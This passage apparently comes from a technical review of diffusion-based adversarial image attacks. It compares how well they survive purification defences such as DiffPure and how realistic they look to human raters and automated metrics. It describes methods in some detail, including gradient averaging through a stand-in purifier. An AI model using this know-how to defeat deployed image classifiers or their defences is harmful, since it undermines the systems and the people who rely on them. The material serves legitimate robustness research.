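Against HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3, Jiang and colleagues also report success rates of 52% to 54% for ACA, 61% to 64% for APA-SG, 71% to 74% for APA-GC and 21% to 26% for NCF. The three defences mislabelled only 1.2% to 3.2% of clean photos, fewer than Inc-v3ens3 does without a filter. The defences may therefore have used their own, more accurate classifiers, so their results can't safely be compared with the no-filter column.

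### IDATA's small losses

Pan and colleagues reused the design of DiffAttack's purifier test, with Mixer-B as both surrogate and victim. They published the drop in success under each purifier, and the final success rates in the table, in per cent, are calculated from those drops.

| Attack | No purifier | NRP | DiffPure | Guided diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 100 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
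| DiffAttack | 83.1 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 56.6 |
| ACA | 92.5 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 71.4 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 98.9 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 78.8 |
| IDATA | 96.4 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 88.4 |

IDATA ranked first on both the drop and the final level. Its lead was largest under guided purification, where it lost 8.0 points while the other diffusion attacks in the test lost 20.1 to 29.8.

Some figures in the DiffPure column may come from the earlier DiffAttack paper. The drops for DiffAttack (13.9 points) and DI-FGSM (52.4) are identical to the changes in that paper, which used a different network, Inception-v3. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The NRP figures do not match in this way.

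IDATA's durability is consistent with the calculation for a 16 × 16 pixel block, because its wavelet constraint rules out finer patterns in the latent. However, the ablation did not include purifiers, so the deeper inversion or the momentum could also be responsible.

### Attacks adapted to the purifier

In all these tests, the attacker ignored the defence. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the optimisation. With DiffPure, this causes the same memory problem as in ACA and IDATA, and its random noise changes the gradient on every run.

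The other attack named DiffAttack, which Kang, Song and Li published in 2023, targets defences that purify images with a diffusion model. It changes the image's pixels, using an additional loss to disturb the purifier's reconstruction at intermediate steps.

DiffHammer (2024) evaluates several purification runs and combines them using a loss modelled on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for problems with hidden variables. DiffBreak (2025) averages gradients over several runs and limits the LPIPS distance instead of the change to each pixel.

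Wang and colleagues compared these attacks with a simple one of their own, PGDTransfer. It is ordinary PGD, but each gradient is an average over five random runs of a purifier $R$:

$$g = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_x J\big(f(R(x; \omega_k)), y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\omega_k$ stands for the random noise of run $k$. To save memory, the attacks use a stand-in purifier that adds as much noise as DiffPure but removes it in only three DDIM steps. The team then tested the pictures on the real DiffPure.

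The attacker knew the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50. The team chose photos the same way and used the same 4/255 pixel limit as in its tests of robust classifiers, though DiffBreak kept its LPIPS limit.

| Attack | How it deals with the purifier | Mislabelled after DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.8 |
| PGD | Ignores it | 6.0 |
| BPDA with averaging | Treats its output as equal to its input when computing gradients | 15.8 |
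| DiffHammer | Combines several runs of the stand-in | 47.2 |
| Diff-PGD | Uses the stand-in without averaging | 49.0 |
| DiffBreak | Averages over runs, with an LPIPS limit | 53.0 |
| DiffAttack (Kang, Song and Li) | Averages over runs and disturbs the reconstruction | 60.0 |
| PGDTransfer | Averages over runs | 63.6 |

Plain PGD fooled the undefended classifier every time, but with DiffPure in place it caused hardly more errors than no attack. Including the stand-in purifier raised the rate from 6.0% to 49.0%, and averaging over five runs raised it to 63.6%.

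This is better evidence that adversarial changes can survive purification than any of DiffAttack's own results, because the classifier, the images and the pixel limit stayed the same. Even a small change can survive if it is optimised through denoising, but the denoising has to resemble the defence. When Wang and colleagues used a simple averaging filter to stand in for the defence, PGDTransfer fooled the classifier on only 7.4% of images after DiffPure.

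BPDA did poorly because its approximation assumes the purifier barely changes its input. That is roughly true of simple filters, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean photos noticeably.

The adapted attacks were also practical. PGDTransfer took 2.3 minutes per picture, and the same pictures fooled the classifier behind four other diffusion purifiers 58.0% to 91.2% of the time. All these rates come from attacks transferred from the stand-in. An attacker who could compute gradients through DiffPure itself might do better, and the ranking of the attacks might change.

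DiffPure is a poor measure of an attack's strength. It removes most small pixel changes that weren't designed to survive it, so comparisons with unadapted pixel attacks favour methods that already make broad changes. Good results for DiffAttack, APA or IDATA show that their changes survive purification, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, but not that these methods would beat a pixel attack adapted to it.

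A fair test would adapt both attacks to the purifier, for instance by passing DiffAttack's decoded picture through the stand-in purifier before the surrogate classifies it. Both attacks would also have to change the pictures by similar amounts. PGDTransfer's pictures had an LPIPS of about 0.026, compared with 0.126 for those Chen and colleagues made with Inception-v3.

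## Do the attacked images still look unchanged?

A success rate counts labels that differ from the original, but a new label is an error only if the picture still shows the original object. Suppose a classifier gives new labels to 60 of 100 attacked pictures, but in 15 of those the attack has turned the object into something else or made it unrecognisable. Only the other 45 count as errors. The published success rates of DiffAttack and ACA include no such correction. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER* that both teams judged their pictures with automated measures alone.

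Fazlija and colleagues set three conditions for an unrestricted adversarial example. People must most often give it the same label as the original, the classifier must label the original correctly but the example incorrectly, and people must not rate the example as noticeably more edited than ordinary photos. The first and third conditions are independent, since a lizard in garish colours is still recognisable but looks edited, and a flawless picture of a different animal looks unedited but fails the first condition.

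### What FID and LPIPS can miss

FID compares whole sets of images, so it can stay low even when the subject of every image changes. If an attack turned 500 images of dogs into convincing cats and 500 images of cats into convincing dogs, the original and attacked sets would have nearly the same features overall, and the FID would be close to zero.

LPIPS would detect that swap because it compares each picture with its own original. But it averages over positions, so it gives little weight to a small region that determines the label. If an attack reshapes a bird's head, which covers 5% of the picture, and changes one layer's features there by 1.0, the average change at that layer is only 0.05. Slightly sharpening the whole photo might change the features by 0.15 everywhere and score three times as high, although the bird is the same. An attacker can also optimise LPIPS directly, as IDATA does,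 which makes a low value weaker evidence that the image looks unchanged.

FID and LPIPS can also disagree. In the DiffAttack paper's tests with VGG-19 as the surrogate, the pixel attack S²I-FGSM had a much worse FID than DiffAttack (82.9 against 63.9) but almost the same LPIPS (0.155 against 0.150). The colour attack NCF had a better FID than S²I-FGSM (70.4) but more than twice its LPIPS (0.392).

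### Trading picture quality for strength

Removing DiffAttack's structure controls lowered average accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised the FID from 63.9 to 96.2. In the same test, standard DiffAttack was weaker than all four combinations of pixel attacks. Without the controls, it was slightly stronger than the best combination and had a slightly lower FID.

In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues consider this second comparison fair because the FIDs are similar. But attacks with similar FIDs can damage images differently. Heavy pixel noise over a dog usually leaves it recognisable, whereas an uncontrolled change to the latent can replace parts of the dog.

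In the tests of the score-based query attack, the strongest transfer attack, APA-GC, had an FID of 72.0. The query attack without prompt guidance had a lower FID, 59.6, and was also more successful. Chen and colleagues argue that optimising for transfer adds visual features of the wrong class to the image. Attackers seem to need less distortion when they can measure the target model's responses than when they have to guess them.

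### How 346 people rated the pictures

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were untouched ImageNet photos, fifty were adversarial examples from a single attack, and six were attention checks.

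The adversarial examples came from white-box attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The team started with 2,966 photos that this network labelled correctly, each showing a single ImageNet object and no obvious editing. Participants saw only attacked photos that had fooled the network.

| Attack | Type | Participants | Success rate (%) | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
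| Zhang and colleagues | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 61 | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

To call an attack imperceptible, the team required evidence that the two mean ratings differed by less than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test cannot provide this, because it may miss a real difference if there are too few participants. They therefore used two one-sided tests, which start from the opposite assumption:

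$$d \le -0.2 \quad \text{or} \quad d \ge 0.2, \qquad d = \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{attacked}}.$$

An attack passes only if the data contradict both halves. The team based the margin of 0.2 on simulations that repeatedly drew 50 participants from the colour-attack studies. The average rating of the real photos alone varied by almost that much between draws.

All six attacks failed the second half, each with a p-value of 1.000. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove a difference, but a p-value this close to 1 means the reverse test would almost certainly show a gap above 0.2. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin.

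The diffusion attacks generally looked more real than the colour attacks. The one exception was SemanticAdv, a 2018 method that shifts only hue and saturation, which was harder to spot than DiffAttack but fooled the classifier much less often. Zhang and colleagues' attack ranked best and NCF worst, which agrees with their own earlier test, where annotators also found their attack far harder to spot than NCF.

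Figures from Fazlija and colleagues suggest that more successful attacks produce pictures that look more edited, although the researchers conclude that success rate does not correlate with how real the pictures look. Ranking their seven attacks by success rate and by how edited the pictures looked gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, their seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack related to the winner of the 2021 competition. Its mean rating of −0.52 practically tied with the best in the table, but it fooled the victim model on only 3.6% of pictures. Seven attacks are a small sample, but the pattern fits the trade-off in the DiffAttack tests.

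Participants in the study knew they were looking for edits and competed for places on a leaderboard, so someone glancing at a picture online would probably notice less. The team also suspects that fooling a robust model requires more noticeable changes than fooling an ordinary one. The images from DiffAttack's own transfer tests, which used ordinary surrogate models, may therefore be harder to spot.

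### Realistic is not the same as unchanged

Participants in SCOOTER judged whether a picture looked edited, not what it showed. ACA's pictures looked more real to them than DiffAttack's, but were much further from their originals in separate tests on ResNet-50 in *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), with an LPIPS of 0.34 against 0.14. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the photos, often with an abstract version of the main object. DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, but it also left unnaturally smooth textures and distorted written text.

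Participants never saw an attacked picture beside its original, so they could not mark ACA down for differences between the two. DiffAttack may leave more visible traces of editing than ACA but preserve the correct label more often. Asking participants to name the object would test this, and the team has published the pictures needed.

### Do automated measures agree with the ratings?

Fazlija and colleagues compared whole sets of images using the same distance formula as FID, but with features from DINOv2, a newer image network. The resulting ranking of attacks was almost the reverse of their participants'. NCF, which people found easiest to spot, had the best score (147), and the attack by Zhang and colleagues had the worst (1,865).

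The number of images may explain much of this reversal. NCF fooled the victim model on about 2,700 images, and Zhang and colleagues' attack on only 241. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix in the formula, which tends to raise the distance even if the images are good. SemanticAdv, which had the second-smallest set, also had the second-worst score. Using the same number of images from each attack would be fairer. DiffAttack's FID tests avoid this problem because every set contains 1,000 images.

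The team also checked whether 15 measures, including LPIPS, could predict the ratings of individual pictures. TOPIQ did best on all three diffusion attacks, but its rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations. Each DiffAttack or ACA picture received only about two ratings on average, so its mean rating depends heavily on who saw it. The pictures from Zhang and colleagues received about ten ratings each and the correlation was still close to zero, which is better evidence that current measures cannot replace human judgement here.

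Fazlija and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a cheaper substitute for human raters, using the same scale. It rated 96% of the untouched photos as real and flagged 89% of DiffAttack's pictures as modified, 61% of ACA's and 29% of Zhang and colleagues'. A full run would cost about $5, versus roughly $293 for a human study. However, GPT-4o missed most of the edits in the pictures that people also found hardest.

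### SCA: storing the photo in the noise

ACA sometimes loses part of a scene. In an example from *SCA*, a woman sitting in a sled beside a standing man disappears from the photo. ACA stores the whole photo in a single latent, so changing that latent can affect the whole generated image. SCA instead stores much of the photo in the random noise that a sampler adds at each denoising step.

1. The method adds a separate draw of noise to the photo for every step $t$. This gives a series of noisy pictures $x_t$.
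2. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a mean $\mu_t$ for the next, cleaner picture. SCA computes the noise that would turn this prediction into the stored picture:

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

3. Denoising from $x_T$ with these stored values of $z_t$ reproduces the photo.
4. The attack changes only $x_T$ and keeps every $z_t$ fixed.

If the predicted mean for one value is 0.30, the stored value is 0.35 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, then $z_t = 0.5$. If the attack moves the mean to 0.32, the sampler still adds 0.1 × 0.5 and gets 0.37. The result keeps the attack's change of 0.02, but the stored noise adds information about the original at every step.

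SCA also replaces ACA's short automatic captions with detailed descriptions from a multimodal language model. This may help, because ACA attributes some of its failures to poor captions. SCA also uses a faster sampler that needs only 10 to 20 steps. It reports success rates and transfer comparable to the leading attacks, at 12 times their speed on average.

In one example, SCA changed only the lettering and the coffee pattern on a cup. This is a much smaller change than the missing woman, though people may notice altered lettering quickly. SCOOTER did not include SCA, so it is unclear how its participants would judge SCA's images.

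### ObjectAdv: changing only the object

Zhao and colleagues designed their own attack, ObjectAdv, to limit the drift by leaving the background alone. They presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference. Like DiffAttack's unsuccessful masks, theirs comes from the cross-attention map for the object's name. DiffAttack applied its mask to the finished picture, whereas ObjectAdv combines the altered and original latents during denoising:

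$$z^* \leftarrow M \times z^* + (1 - M) \times z.$$

The decoder then turns the combined latent into a single picture. An additional loss smooths the join by penalising broad differences between the original and altered self-attention maps near the edge. To find these differences, the method widens the mask slightly and uses a Fourier transform.

ObjectAdv also switches the prompt. It first denoises with the correct label and then, for the final details, uses a similar but wrong label suggested by ChatGPT. In one example, it started with "lorikeet" and switched to a kind of cockatoo. Using the wrong label from the start deformed the bird.

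The ablation used white-box attacks on ResNet-50. Without a mask, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of pictures with an FID of 39.6. Adding the mask lowered the FID to 26.8 and reduced the success rate by only 0.3 points. Removing the edge smoother raised the FID to 30.5. These results suggest that the mask and the smoother both improve picture quality, but they do not show how the mask affects transfer to other models, where DiffAttack's masks failed.

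The ObjectAdv paper's FID comparison with DiffAttack is unreliable. Its figure of 62.6 for DiffAttack matches the original DiffAttack paper, where untouched photos score 57.8. ObjectAdv's 26.8 is far below the score for untouched photos, so the two methods' figures almost certainly use different reference sets. LPIPS is a safer comparison, and ObjectAdv scored 0.053 against DiffAttack's 0.137.

Zhao and colleagues then screened out poor-quality pictures and recalculated the success rates, apparently counting each rejected picture as a failure. The table shows their results averaged over five networks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on pixel error and is higher when two pictures are more alike.

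| Attack | No screening (%) | PSNR above 22 (%) | FID below 45 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 62.0 | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| DiffAttack with its own mask | 36.7 | 28.7 | 20.3 |
| ACA | 58.7 | 6.7 | 43.8 |
| AdvDiff | 62.5 | 0.3 | 44.0 |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3 | 40.8 | 45.3 |
| ObjectAdv, last denoising step only | 50.5 | 44.9 | 50.5 |

Without screening, ObjectAdv transfers less well than DiffAttack but better than DiffAttack with its mask. With either screen, both ObjectAdv versions outperform the other attacks in the table. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the other attacks transfer well mainly because they distort the images.

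The PSNR and FID screens are too crude to prove that the attacked images look unchanged. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $10 \log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error. A threshold of 22 allows a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255, which largely restores the pixel limit that unrestricted attacks deliberately drop. A pixel attack limited to 16/255 always scores at least 24, so it would pass even if its noise were obvious. AdvDiff generates new pictures with no original, so its PSNR has little meaning. FID describes a set of images, and the paper does not explain how it was used to select individual ones.

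SCOOTER offers weak evidence of a link between distortion and transfer. For each attacked image, Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of four other networks it fooled. DiffAttack images that fooled more networks looked slightly more edited to participants. The rank correlation between transfer and realism was −0.16 for DiffAttack and −0.07 for ACA. The small number of ratings per image may hide a stronger link.

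Preserving the background also does little to keep the original label correct, because the label depends mainly on the object. ObjectAdv concentrates its changes on the object and prompts the generator to add details of a similar class, so an image could have a low LPIPS even if its object has changed enough to make the new label correct. Zhao and colleagues used only automated measures, none of which can establish that an altered image of a lorikeet still shows a lorikeet.
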